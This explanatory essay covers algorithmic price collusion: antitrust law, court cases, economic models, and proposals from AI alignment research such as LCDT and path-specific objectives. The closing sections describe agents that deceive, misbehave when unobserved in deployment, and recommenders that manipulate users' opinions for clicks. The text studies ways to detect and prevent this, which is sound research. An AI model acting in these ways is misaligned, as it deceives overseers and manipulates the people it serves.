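Sethi, an economic analyst, thinks Section 1 of the Sherman Act already covers collusive algorithms. In Sethi's reading of the case law, courts regard interdependent pricing as coordination but tolerate it for two practical reasons. Parallel prices alone do not prove coordination, and, as Turner argued, courts have no workable way to stop it.

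Sethi argues that software removes both problems. Experts can read a program or run a copy of it to find out whether it rewards and punishes. A court can then order the firm to delete, redesign or retrain it, without saying what the price should be. As evidence that this is practical, Sethi cites the FTC's allegation that Amazon switched Project Nessie on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019. If a firm can switch off such a program, using it is an avoidable act, which a court could treat as a plus factor.

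Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting chair of the FTC, had resisted this kind of distinction in a 2017 speech. She suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob" and asking whether the conduct would still be illegal. If Bob may watch rivals' prices and respond to them, she saw no reason why software may not. Others have compared pricing programs to binoculars that help one petrol station read another's sign, and no court would ban binoculars for that use.

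Sethi replies that binoculars only gather information, which a firm may use to compete or to collude, whereas a program contains a definite rule for using it. The reply works well against a program that is explicitly instructed to punish undercutting. Bob's employer could deny that Bob planned to do this, but a firm can't deny that the instruction is in its code.

It works less well for simpler rules. Sethi would treat a formula such as "0.998 × the rival's price" as plainly collusive, because it follows a rival's price both up and down. But the formula for A's best price, 3 plus a quarter of B's price, also follows B's price up and down, and A would use this formula if it obeyed an order to ignore B's reactions. A test that treated every rule based on a rival's price as collusive would therefore treat this one as collusive too.

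A formula's effect on prices can also depend on the other firm's program. Sethi describes two Amazon sellers of the same biology textbook. One set its price at 0.99830 times the other's, while the other set its price at 1.27059 times the first's. Each full round of adjustments raised the price by about 27%, and it eventually passed $23 million. If both sellers had used the first formula, the price would have fallen at every step. An expert who read only the first seller's code could not have predicted whether the price would rise or fall.

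Sethi has a point about how such formulas affect a rival that looks ahead. If B's program always charges 0.998 times A's price, A cannot gain customers by undercutting it, and A's most profitable price is about 5.50. If B's program uses the best-price formula instead, A's most profitable price is about 4.21, which is much closer to the competitive price of 4 but still above it. The two formulas differ in degree, so a court would need to decide how much a program may follow its rival's price.

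Sethi notes that deleting a program that learns is not enough, because its replacement may learn the same thing. One suggested remedy is to subtract a penalty from the program's reward when its strategy resembles a reward–punishment scheme. Another is to withhold rivals' past prices from the program while still letting it respond to their "current or recent prices". This exception could undo the second remedy, since the programs in the 2018 simulations stored only the previous period's prices and still learned to punish.

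Pricing algorithms therefore make collusion easier to remedy, but do less to make it easier to prove. A court can order a firm to delete a collusive program, but it must first identify the program as collusive, which requires a definition of collusion that does not also cover ordinary competition.

### Rules about timing and data

A government could also regulate the conditions under which programs set prices without regulating their reasoning. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* that pricing programs can raise prices without collusion, and that a single firm with a superior program can start the increase.

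The two-firm market has a simple version of this. Suppose B's program reprices instantly and always charges its best price given A's current one, while A changes its price slowly. A knows that B will follow it part of the way up, so A charges about 4.21 and B's program responds with about 4.05. Each firm earns slightly more than the 18 it would earn if both charged 4, and customers pay more. B's program contains no threats and ignores its effect on A, so deleting it for collusion would make no sense.

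MacKay and Weinstein propose rules on "when and how firms set prices". Such rules could limit how often a firm changes its prices or what data its program uses. If both firms had to set their prices at the same moment each day, B could not react to A's price before customers had bought, and A would lose its reason to charge 4.21. An inspector could check compliance by looking at when the prices changed.

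A daily limit would do little about reward–punishment schemes, though. Patient firms can sustain high prices even when rivals take years to react, so a one-day delay hardly weakens the threat of punishment. A limit on data might do more, but it would also keep the firm from using market facts it needs to compete, and the program might infer those facts from the firm's own sales.

### What the law restricts so far

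American legislators and courts have mostly dealt with shared data and agreements. A court can look for these without asking what a firm expected its rivals to do.

California's AB 325 is mainly about agreement. Its text, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16729*, prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It separately prohibits coercing anyone into adopting a price that such an algorithm recommends. An algorithm is common if two or more persons use it and it draws on competitors' data to influence a price. Legislators dropped an early draft's broader ban on algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025). The law has been in force since 1 January 2026. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing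 Algorithms* points out that it does not affect a firm that uses its own proprietary program. It would therefore not apply to Harrington's two booksellers if each had its own program.

AB 325 also makes it easier to bring a case under California's antitrust statute. A plaintiff no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action, but must still prove the agreement to win.

Under New York's rent-pricing law, reproduced in FindLaw's *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units*, a landlord enters an unlawful agreement by knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". Rosenberg & Estis' *Algorithmic Pricing* summarizes this as software that collects information from other owners and combines it to recommend rents. The landlord need not have agreed with anybody in the ordinary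 sense. The legislature avoided the problem of proving such an agreement by attaching liability to the use of the software, which a court can observe.

The law took effect on 15 December 2025, but a federal judge has since blocked the state from enforcing part of it. RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, brought the challenge. Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that the judge found the company "marginally" likely to succeed in arguing that the law restricts speech protected by the First Amendment. New York has asked the judge to reconsider, which RealPage opposes, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*. If RealPage's argument prevails, it could threaten other restrictions on software that recommends prices, whatever they require the software to ignore.

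RealPage's own antitrust cases also concern data and agreement. The Justice Department alleged that landlords who used the software charged within 5% of its recommended rent more than 85% of the time. One executive described the benefit to landlords as being able to "move in unison versus against each other". The department has settled with RealPage, but a group of states is still suing and says the settlement does not resolve its claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. In a separate Tennessee case, a judge has given final approval to about $360 million in settlements between renters and dozens of landlords, according to Law360's *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*.

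An earlier ruling in the Tennessee case came fairly close to examining how landlords expected one another to behave. The renters alleged that landlords who joined RealPage began to put higher rents ahead of filling empty flats. The court found this contrary to a landlord's self-interest in a competitive market and let the case continue. As in Panner's test for the mobile carriers, the question was whether the conduct would have been profitable if the others had not gone along. But the court used the answer as evidence of an agreement, and did not treat the landlords' expectations as an offence in themselves.

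*Gibson v. Cendyn* shows how much still depends on agreement under federal law. Cendyn sells price recommendations to hotels and has said that its clients accept them 90% of the time. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against hotel customers who challenged the arrangement. As Sethi describes the decision, competitors who all subscribe to the same service are engaged only in conscious parallelism. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

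Of these cases, only the FTC's suit over Project Nessie directly concerns anticipation. The program allegedly looked for products on which rivals would follow a price rise, and reversed the rise if a rival did not follow. In September 2024 a judge allowed this claim to proceed under Section 5, the provision Harrington had suggested. The judge treated Nessie as the conduct of one firm, which the FTC can challenge only if it also shows anticompetitive intent. So even in this case, forecasting rivals' responses would not be unlawful by itself.

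The complaint also describes another Amazon program that a ban on anticipating responses would be harder to apply to. This program never cut a price first but immediately matched any rival's discount. The FTC says Amazon used it to discourage discounting, and that Walmart withdrew discounts on hundreds of thousands of products as a result. The program needed only a rival's current price to match a discount. The people who chose the program, rather than the program itself, expected rivals to stop discounting, and the FTC supports its account of their reasoning with Amazon's internal documents.

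## Would ignoring responses be enough to prevent the harm?

If the FTC is right about Amazon's matching program, a program can keep prices up without predicting anything. Several results also show that a ban like Harrington's, which covers threats, would not be enough to prevent the harm, and some show that much broader bans would fail too. These results contradict economists' usual assumption that when firms price profitably, only threats can hold prices above the competitive level.

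### A leader and a follower

In the earlier example of a slow firm A and a fast firm B, A led, B followed, and both charged more than 4 without any threats. Because B always charges 3 plus a quarter of A's price, A's sales are

10 − 2 × (A's price) + (3 + A's price ÷ 4) = 13 − 1.75 × (A's price).

If B's price were fixed, A would lose two sales for each increase of 1 in its own price. Here A loses only 1.75, because B responds by raising its price by 0.25. A's profit, (A's price − 1) × (13 − 1.75 × A's price), is therefore highest at a price of about 4.21. B responds with a price of about 4.05, so A earns 18.08 and B earns 18.65.

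Economists long doubted that this happens much in practice. Once B has settled on 4.05, A would rather charge 4.01 than 4.21, so A seems to have no reason to stick to the higher price. Brown and MacKay (2019) argue in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* that software gives A a reason. If B's program reprices much faster than A can, B will respond to a price cut before A has gained much from it.

They collected hourly prices of allergy drugs at five large online retailers. Two of the retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them once a week, early on Sunday. When a weekly retailer changed a product's price, the two fastest retailers changed theirs more often over the next three days. The weekly retailers charged about 30% more than the fastest one for identical products.

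The model predicts that the slower firm will charge more, but only 4% more (4.21 versus 4.05). Other differences between the retailers, such as how loyal their customers are, may explain much of the 30%. Using a model fitted to these retailers, Brown and MacKay estimated that the differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%.

Competition may not remove the gap in repricing speed, because the slower firm benefits from it too. If both firms reprice equally often, and neither commits to a rule for following the other, prices return to the competitive level. In one of Brown and MacKay's examples, a firm as fast as its rival would pay up to 8% of its profit to become slower.

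A fast pricing program can push a rival's price up as well as follow it. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) considers a firm that commits to a fast pricing rule for a long time, against a rival that cares only about current profits. Such a rival cannot take part in ordinary collusion, because the threat of a future price war doesn't affect its decisions. But the fast program can undercut it within the current period. In an example where the competitive price is 1 and the price that maximizes joint profits is 2, the fast firm charges 1.93 and pushes its rival's price up to 2.15.

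That program punishes its rival, but a simple formula can also lead a rival to charge more, even if the rival doesn't know the program exists. Suppose A's program always charges 92% of B's price, while B ignores A and adjusts its own price by trial and error. When B raises its price by 1, A's price rises by 0.92, so B loses 1.08 sales instead of 2. B settles at about 5.13 and A at about 4.72. A earns 21.17, more than the 20.25 it would get if both charged 5.50, and B earns 18.42.

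### A program that never reacts

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) examines whether prices could stay high if one firm's program did not react to anything. In the main model, two sellers with no costs compete for a buyer who will pay up to 1 and buys from whichever seller is cheaper. If prices are in whole cents, competition in a single round drives them to 2 cents or less.

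One seller, the *learner*, uses a program with low regret, so it learns to price well against its rival's actual prices. The other seller, the *optimizer*, draws its price at random from the same fixed distribution every round, whatever the learner does.

Suppose the optimizer is equally likely to draw any price between 0 and 1. A learner that charges p sells whenever the optimizer draws a higher price, so it earns p × (1 − p) on average. The learner earns the most, 0.25 a round, by charging 0.50. The optimizer then sells when it draws less than 0.50, and earns 0.125 a round on average. The buyer pays about 0.38 on average, although the competitive price is close to zero.

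The optimizer can do better by choosing its distribution carefully. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the best one for up to 200 possible prices. With 100 prices, that distribution makes every price from 0.36 to 0.98 almost equally profitable for the learner, with 0.98 slightly ahead. The learner therefore charges 0.98 and sells only when the optimizer draws a higher price, which happens a little over a third of the time. The optimizer makes the other sales at lower prices. On average, each earns about 0.37 and the buyer pays about 0.74.

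Neither program contains a threat. The optimizer's program cannot respond to a price cut, and the learner's program just looks for the best price against the prices it has faced. Yet neither seller can gain much by switching programs. Against a fixed distribution of prices, the learner cannot earn more than the best single price would. The optimizer could earn 0.97 in any one round by undercutting the learner, but doing so regularly would lead the learner to lower its price. When the learner meets a somewhat stricter regret standard, no program earns the optimizer noticeably more than the right fixed distribution. The two programs are therefore in equilibrium, even though the prices in a given round are not.

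The researchers computed the 0.74 figure but proved only that prices stay above some fixed fraction of the maximum. Their proof guarantees an optimizer who prices at random only about 1% of what a monopolist would earn. They also showed that the optimizer doesn't need a sophisticated strategy, since any strategy that earns it at least as much as random pricing keeps prices well above the competitive level. But when both sellers use common low-regret programs, prices fall to the competitive level.

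The size of the effect depends heavily on the market. In this model, the buyer always buys, and only from the cheaper seller. But in the market of firms A and B, the learner's best price depends only on the optimizer's average price, so the optimizer gains nothing by randomising. Its best program charges a constant 4.21 and the learner settles at 4.05, which is the same outcome as in the leader-follower case.

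### Programs that leave rivals out

In each of these cases, at least one firm profits from the way the other responds. Prices can also rise when neither firm's program takes its rival into account.

Many pricing programs estimate demand from a firm's own prices and sales. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, cite an estimate that only 2.4% of sellers of popular Amazon products used algorithms that considered competitors' prices. Ignoring competitors' prices simplifies the problem but can badly distort the demand estimate.

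| A's price | B's price | A's sales |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 |

If A alone raises its price from 4 to 5, it loses two sales, but if B also raises its price by 1, A loses only one. When the prices tend to move together, a program that uses only A's prices and sales will therefore underestimate how much customers care about price. If the two prices have always moved together, A's sales appear to be 10 minus its price, and the best price on that estimate is 5.50. B's program makes the same error. If their past prices were unrelated, each program estimates the loss correctly and both settle at 4, as Hansen and colleagues show for markets of this type. In an intermediate case, where each price tends to move half as far as the other, both firms settle at 4.60.

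Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015), in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*, studied two firms that keep re-estimating demand in this way. The outcome depended on what the firms knew at the start:

- **They know how many sales a price rise costs them.** Prices converge to the competitive level.
- **They know only what they would sell at a price of zero.** Prices converge to the level that maximises joint profit. In the example, a firm that knows it would sell 10 units at zero and sees itself selling 6 at a price of 4 infers that each rise of 1 costs one sale.
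- **They know neither.** Prices can end up above or below the competitive level, depending on where they start.

The third case is the most realistic. Cooper and colleagues constructed a short price history that would lead to each final price. These histories show that high prices can persist, but not how often they would arise.

Hansen and colleagues let the programs choose their own experiments using UCB, a standard method that picks the price with the highest total of average profit so far plus a bonus for prices rarely tried. They proved that if two of these programs choose between a high and a low price, and demand has no random variation, both end up charging the high price almost all the time.

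We can see why with prices of 5.50 and 4. Each program starts by trying both prices once. If they try them in the same order, each records a profit of 20.25 at 5.50 and 18 at 4. If they try them in opposite orders, each records 13.50 at 5.50 and 22.50 at 4. Either way, the two programs have identical records and follow the same rule, so they charge the same price in every later period. From then on, they learn only that 5.50 brings in 20.25 and 4 brings in 18, and never what either would earn by undercutting alone.

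Random variation in demand breaks this pattern by giving the two programs different records. In simulations where the competitive price was 0.40 and the price that maximized joint profit was 0.80, the median price was 0.75 when profits were least noisy and 0.47 when they were noisiest. The median was lower still, at 0.41 or 0.42 for every noise level, when each program picked a price at random 1% of the time and otherwise charged the price that had been most profitable so far.

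Hansen and colleagues also looked at 830 products on Amazon. Where demand seemed steadiest, the top two sellers' prices moved together more closely and were higher relative to other sellers' prices, as their theory predicts. However, they could not see the sellers' algorithms or costs, and they do not claim that the theory is the only explanation.

Later studies differ on how common the problem is. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) tested a range of programs that learn from their own profits. Prices stayed high only when a small number of sellers all used the same version of UCB or Q-learning. When sellers used different programs, prices soon became competitive, and the effect of UCB was much weaker with more than three sellers.

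Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, are less reassuring about programs that fit a demand curve, which Bichler and colleagues did not focus on. In their model, firms first try random prices independently. Suppose A and B both try prices close to 3.50. Each estimates demand correctly and raises its price to about 3.88. But the two prices have now risen together, and this joint move soon outweighs the small independent experiments in the data. Both programs then underestimate how many sales they would lose by raising their prices, and prices climb to 5.50. If they had started around 5, they would have stayed there. These exact results require small experiments, a long run and the same average starting price. With two firms, though, at least a quarter of all possible pairs of average starting prices lead to prices above the competitive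 level.

Baek and colleagues also found high prices in simulations based on Boston's rental market, especially when landlords started with similar rents. A fairly simple remedy seems to exist. Baek and colleagues report that two other 2026 papers, by Light and Wang and by Yang and colleagues, found that prices become competitive if each firm keeps making small random price changes of its own. This fails if the firms' random changes are correlated or the firms copy one another's prices.

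### Is this collusion?

Harrington, like Calvano and his colleagues, says collusion requires a reward–punishment scheme. By this definition, two firms are not colluding if their programs both underestimate customers' sensitivity to price. Either firm could earn more by correcting its program's mistake.

Others define collusion by its result. Bichler and colleagues follow Abada and co-authors in counting as collusion any persistent supracompetitive prices that learning algorithms produce without anyone designing them to, because the harm to customers comes from the price, not the strategy behind it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition may need to cover strategies without explicit threats. MacKay and Weinstein instead treat such prices as a harm separate from collusion.

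Even the definition based on punishment doesn't clearly separate collusion from competition. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, points out that a firm may respond to a rival's price cut by lowering its own price simply because the lower price is now the most profitable. This response discourages the original cut, but it is also how ordinary competition brings prices down. Dorner thinks only punishment that costs the punisher money is strong evidence of an attempt to collude.

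The narrower definition seems more useful here because it separates cases that need different remedies. Deleting a threat doesn't correct a bad demand estimate. A firm might correct the estimate on its own, since at a price of 5.50 it could gain 2.53 a period by cutting to 4.375. But Hansen and colleagues note that firms may jointly prefer to keep using the faulty models because they all earn more with them.

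### What is left of the four bans

The table shows whether each ban would prevent these high prices if every firm obeyed it.

| Ban | Leader and follower | Learner and optimizer | Programs that leave rivals out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-data ban | Mostly works | Fails | Fails |
| No-forecast ban | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Fixed-forecast ban | Works if it covers the leader's reasoning | Works if it covers the choice of program | Fails |
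| No-influence ban | Works if it covers the leader's reasoning | Works if it covers the choice of program | Fails |

A no-data ban hampers the follower, which has to infer the leader's price from its own sales instead of looking it up. It does not stop the learner or the optimizer, because the learner's low-regret program can run using only its own profits, and the optimizer could find a good distribution by trial and error. A no-forecast ban still lets the follower look up today's price, and the leader can discover by experimenting that a price of 4.21 earns the most.

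The two narrower bans do better because they remove the reason for the high price. A leader that took B's price as given would charge 4, and an optimizer that took the learner's 0.98 as given would undercut it. But an inspector who read only the programs would miss both violations, because the follower's program contains the formula a court might order it to use and the optimizer's program is a list of probabilities. The strategic conditioning happens in the mind of the slower firm's manager or of whoever chose the optimizer's program, which raises Breyer's question again. If the leader found 4.21 by experimenting, perhaps nobody anticipated B's reactions. The narrower bans would then apply only if a demand estimate that includes those reactions counts as a forecast of B.

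Programs that leave rivals out comply with all four bans and can still charge 5.50. A no-data ban could make matters worse by forcing firms to use such programs. If A's program could include B's price in its estimate, and the two prices had sometimes moved separately, it would learn that raising its own price from 4 to 5 loses two sales.

Preventing this harm would require a positive duty to set the best price given rivals' actual prices. A firm that charged 5.50 when its rival also charged 5.50 would break that duty even if it didn't know the rival existed.

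## Can the ban be stated precisely for a general agent?

The bans so far have concerned prices. AI alignment researchers want one that covers any action and any response, such as a person's decision to trust an AI system or to switch it off. They have found ways to state it exactly, but someone must first draw a diagram of the agent's situation and mark which parts are other agents' decisions. Most objections are about getting that diagram right.

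### Causal influence diagrams

A *causal influence diagram* is a graph of decisions, chance events and payoffs whose arrows show what affects what. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to work out what an AI system has a reason to influence.

One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and this is the only effect the designers want. But the posts also affect the user's opinions, which affect clicks, so the system might earn more clicks by stirring up emotions that make the user more predictable.

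Everitt and colleagues test for an unwanted incentive by keeping the agent's best action fixed and supposing that one variable takes the value it would have had after a different action. If the agent's expected payoff changes, the agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over that variable. In the two-firm market, suppose B matches whatever A charges, so that A does best by charging 5.50 and earns 20.25. If A still charged 5.50 but B charged 4, as it would have if A had cut its price to 4, A would earn 13.50. A therefore has an instrumental control incentive over B's price.

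They also proved that such an incentive can exist exactly when the diagram has a chain of arrows from the agent's action, through the variable, to the agent's payoff. Here the chain runs from A's price to B's price to A's profit. If the firms set their prices once, at the same moment, no arrow runs from A's price to B's and the incentive disappears.

The check cannot show how strong an incentive is, because the chain looks the same whether B matches all of a price cut or only a quarter of it. The proof also covers only diagrams with a single decision, so B has to be modeled as a fixed rule rather than a decision-maker with its own aims.

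A designer who finds an unwanted chain can try to break it. For the recommender, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts, instead of the user's actual clicks. The system then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions.

### LCDT

In the 2021 post *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, alignment researchers proposed breaking every chain that runs through another agent. Their starting point was causal decision theory (CDT), which recommends the action with the best expected consequences. The L stands for "lonely". An LCDT agent chooses in three steps:

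1. It finds every agent's decision that its action could affect, including its own later decisions.
2. It cuts the last arrow leading from its action to each of those decisions. It then replaces each decision with its average under the agent's *prior* over its own actions, meaning how likely it thought each action was before choosing.
3. It picks the action with the highest expected payoff in the altered diagram.

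Suppose again that B matches A's price, that A can charge 5.50 or 4, and that A's prior gives each price an even chance.

| | Ordinary causal reasoner expects B to charge | Expected profit | LCDT agent expects B to charge | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A charges 5.50 | 5.50 | 20.25 | 5.50 or 4, equally likely | 16.875 |
| A charges 4 | 4 | 18 | 5.50 or 4, equally likely | 20.25 |

The ordinary reasoner holds its price at 5.50 and the LCDT agent cuts to 4. The LCDT agent then earns 18 instead of the 20.25 it expected, because B matches the cut. It would cut under any prior over B's prices, since 4 earns more than 5.50 against either one.

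The prior does matter if A can charge any price. A then charges 3 plus a quarter of the price it expects from B, so it charges about 4.19 with the even prior. If A assumes that it will repeat its last price, its price falls step by step towards 4, as it does when each firm takes the other's last price as given. Only a prior that puts A's price at 4, the competitive price, correctly predicts A's own choice. The post leaves open how an agent should arrive at its prior, and a commenter pointed out that it also leaves open whether the prior may take earlier events into account.

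LCDT is a precise version of the order Breyer could not word. Unlike an order to charge a particular price, it doesn't require a court to know A's costs or its customers' demand, because A uses its own estimates of both.

It is also slightly milder than the fixed-forecast ban seemed to be. If A chooses its price and stock together, it expects to sell 6.75 units at a price of 4 and orders too much. But if A sets the price first and orders stock as a separate decision, the stock order has no effect on B for the ban to cut. A can use everything it knows about B, predict that B will match the price, and order the correct 6 units.

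The researchers designed LCDT to prevent deception. They thought deception was too hard to define, so they looked for a broader category that includes it and is easier to rule out. One of their test problems takes an agent through training stages, where an overseer is watching, and deployment stages, where nobody is. The agent can't tell which stage it is in. Misbehaving earns 1 in training and 4 in deployment, and ends the run. Behaving well earns nothing and moves the agent to the next stage.

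With one stage of each kind, an agent that could commit to a policy in advance would misbehave five eighths of the time and earn about 1.56 on average. An LCDT agent always misbehaves and earns 1, because it assumes it cannot affect the overseer and so has no reason to behave well in the training stages. The researchers want this result because the overseer sees the misbehaviour during training and can correct it. For the same reason, an LCDT pricing agent would not lower its prices just because a regulator was watching.

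LCDT sets no limit on how far ahead an agent may plan, although such a limit is the more usual way to make an agent myopic. An LCDT agent could take the first step towards building a factory if it expected to continue the work later and the result didn't depend on anyone else's decision. But it would never give up profit today to punish a rival and so change the rival's later decisions.

### Path-specific objectives

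In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) cut only the chains that a designer chooses. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a good reward for it and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. Examples include a person's political beliefs and the market price of an asset, where deliberately influencing the price may count as illegal manipulation.

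A *path-specific objective* rewards an agent for the effects of its action except those that pass through the delicate part. To calculate the reward, the designer sets the delicate part to the value it would have had if the agent had taken some default action. If the designer has a trustworthy default policy, they can simulate what would happen under it. Otherwise they can estimate how the delicate part usually develops, or assume that it stays as it is.

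In one of their examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent could push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person will keep blocking the short way, so it goes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. It can therefore respond to changes in the delicate part but has no reason to cause them.

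If B's price is the delicate part and its default is 5.50, A expects 22.50 from cutting its price to 4 and 20.25 from holding, so it cuts. If the default is instead a random choice between the two prices, the calculation is the same as in the LCDT example. The default serves the same purpose as LCDT's prior, except that the designer chooses it.

The two proposals differ most in which effects they cut. LCDT cuts the effect of A's action on every agent's decision, and A's customers are agents too. If the diagram includes their decisions to buy, an LCDT agent assumes that its price has no effect on its sales. Under the even prior it expects to sell 5.25 units whatever it charges, so it would charge the highest price allowed, 5.50. The earlier calculation works only because it treats customers as a demand curve. With a path-specific objective, a designer can exclude A's effect on B's price but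 keep its effect on customers. A can also still plan for how its action will affect its own later decisions, which LCDT rules out.

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on simulated recommenders with ten types of user and ten types of article. It slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Preferences still drifted, though. Some drift occurred even when a program recommended articles at random, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw.

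Removing an incentive therefore makes an agent safe only if its unintended side effects are mostly harmless, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. Markets don't always meet this condition, since programs that leave rivals out of their models can drive prices up without any incentive to influence anyone.

When an action's effects unfold over several steps, designers cannot use experiments alone to measure the effect that a path-specific objective rewards. They need a simulation or extra assumptions to estimate it. For a pricing agent, that means modelling what B would have charged if A had acted differently.

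### Removing deception, and help along with it

In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), Sahbane, Ward and Åslund tried path-specific objectives in two small games. They used a definition of deception that Ward had developed with other colleagues. Under this definition, one agent deceives another about something if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other holds a false belief about the matter, and the first agent does not share that belief.

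The first game has a defender who is strong nine times out of ten, and an attacker who wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender earns 2 if it is not attacked, and another 1 if it stands firm when strong or retreats when weak. The attacker sees only whether the defender stands firm. A weak defender earns 2 by bluffing but only 1 by retreating and being attacked. When the researchers removed the arrow from the defender's action to the attacker's decision during training, the weak defender learned to retreat. By these payoffs, honesty lowers the defender's average earnings only from 2.9 to 2.8.

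In the second game, an adviser sees a number that a bettor cannot see, and the bettor's only information is the adviser's report. The adviser usually earns something when the bettor guesses correctly, but one time in ten it would earn more from a particular wrong guess. After the researchers removed the arrow, the adviser learned nothing, because every payoff depended on influencing the bettor, and giving useful advice is also strategic conditioning.

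Sahbane and colleagues got better results with *shielding*, which checks each new policy for deception during training and rejects any that fail. It produced the best honest policy in both games. However, these were one-step games in which the other agent never changed its policy. The check also went through every possible situation, which may be impractical in larger problems. Shielding needs a definition of the forbidden behaviour too. To shield a pricing agent, someone would have to define a collusive policy, as Harrington's ban also requires.

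### What counts as an agent?

LCDT protects only the decisions that the diagram marks as belonging to agents. The post acknowledges that if the diagram represented a person as a collection of small mechanical parts, none of them an agent, LCDT would allow the AI to deceive that person.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions came to have different effects. For example, a mouse runs right because the cheese is usually there. If experimenters start putting the cheese on the left and let the mouse learn this, it will run left. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it won't change its size when someone widens the pipe. Kenton and colleagues proved that such experiments correctly identify the agents and their goals under certain assumptions, including that every agent always chooses its best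 policy.

Suppose B's matching rule is a single line of code. The code would keep matching even if the market changed so that matching lost money, so it is not an agent by this test. The ban would therefore fail against the simplest kind of pricing program, because an LCDT agent could count on B's response and hold its price at 5.50.

Kenton and colleagues discuss the same problem with a thermostat. On its own it is not an agent, because it would not adapt if someone changed the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. The same goes for many AI systems whose policies no longer change after training. On this wider definition, B's code and the manager who would rewrite it are one agent, and A is not allowed to count on the matching. But an LCDT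 agent would also have to assume that opening a window has no effect on the thermostat. Neither definition seems right for a ban, which should cover rivals' pricing software but not household appliances.

Researchers disagree about whether a system's history should matter. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) defines agency by whether an observer can consistently interpret a machine as solving a decision problem with incomplete information, regardless of how the machine came about.

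The LCDT researchers hope an AI system might learn the concept of an agent by itself, or copy the way people apply it. People tend to see agents where there are none, so a system that copied them would at least err on the side of caution. But each thing the system wrongly marks as an agent is one more thing whose response it must ignore when it plans.

### Groups and institutions

Kenton and colleagues treat a firm that sets prices as one agent, but a closer look might show a manager, a pricing program and a board, each making its own decisions. In a summary of their work, also called *Discovering Agents*, they say that whether something is a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes. A demand curve, for example, represents thousands of customers' decisions without showing any of them.

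The choice of variables can also hide an incentive. In a common design for learning systems, a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an actor picks the action with the highest estimate. The critic is trained only to be accurate, and the actor only to follow the critic's estimates. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano noted that a plausible diagram of this system shows no incentive to influence the world, although the system as a whole is clearly trying to. Kenton and colleagues' method shows that the diagram is wrong because it doesn't represent the actor as an agent. But the single-agent check doesn't apply to a diagram with two agents, and they say a version for several agents still needs to be developed. The incentive does appear if the diagram treats the two parts as one agent.

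The same could happen inside firm A. One program might estimate the profit at each price, including the effect of B's reaction, and another might pick the price with the highest estimate. Neither program has a plan to influence B, but together they hold the price at 5.50. A ban would therefore have to treat everything that helps set A's price as one agent.

### Influence that returns through the data

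An agent might also learn about its influence indirectly. A commenter on the LCDT post imagined an agent that is sure it cannot affect people but notices that when similar agents did X, people did Y 90% of the time. It might then value X for the sake of Y. The reply was that a true LCDT agent may learn this pattern but cannot use it, because it cuts the connection between X and Y when deciding.

That reply works if the diagram shows the other agent's decision separately. But suppose A's program estimates demand only from A's own past prices and sales. If B has always matched A's price, 5.50 looks like the best price, as it did for the programs that leave rivals out. The estimate already includes B's reaction, and the diagram contains no decision by B to cut off. An LCDT agent with this diagram would hold its price at 5.50 and comply with the rule.

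Kenton and colleagues found the same weakness in the proposal to reward a recommender for predicted clicks. If the designers train the prediction model on past users' clicks, as is common, those clicks already reflect how earlier recommendations changed people's opinions. The recommender can then increase its reward by changing opinions, even though the diagram looks safe. Everitt and colleagues had anticipated part of this and suggested predicting the clicks each post would get if the user saw that post alone. Firm A could similarly estimate its sales at each of its own prices while B's price stays fixed. That requires data on B's price, including periods in which the two prices moved separately.

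### Actions that change what others can do

An action can affect which options another agent has, as well as which one it chooses. A commenter gave the example of an LCDT agent considering whether to burn a man's kite. The man can move the kite left, move it right or gesture angrily, but if the kite is gone he can only gesture. The LCDT agent has to assume that its action doesn't affect what he does, so it may be almost certain that burning the kite would destroy it and still expect him to go on flying it.

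Another commenter replied that the model would still give an answer, though an odd one, in which the man goes through the motions of flying a kite that isn't there. One of the LCDT researchers accepted the contradiction. The agent can keep an accurate picture of the world for every other purpose, because the contradiction arises only when it makes a decision.

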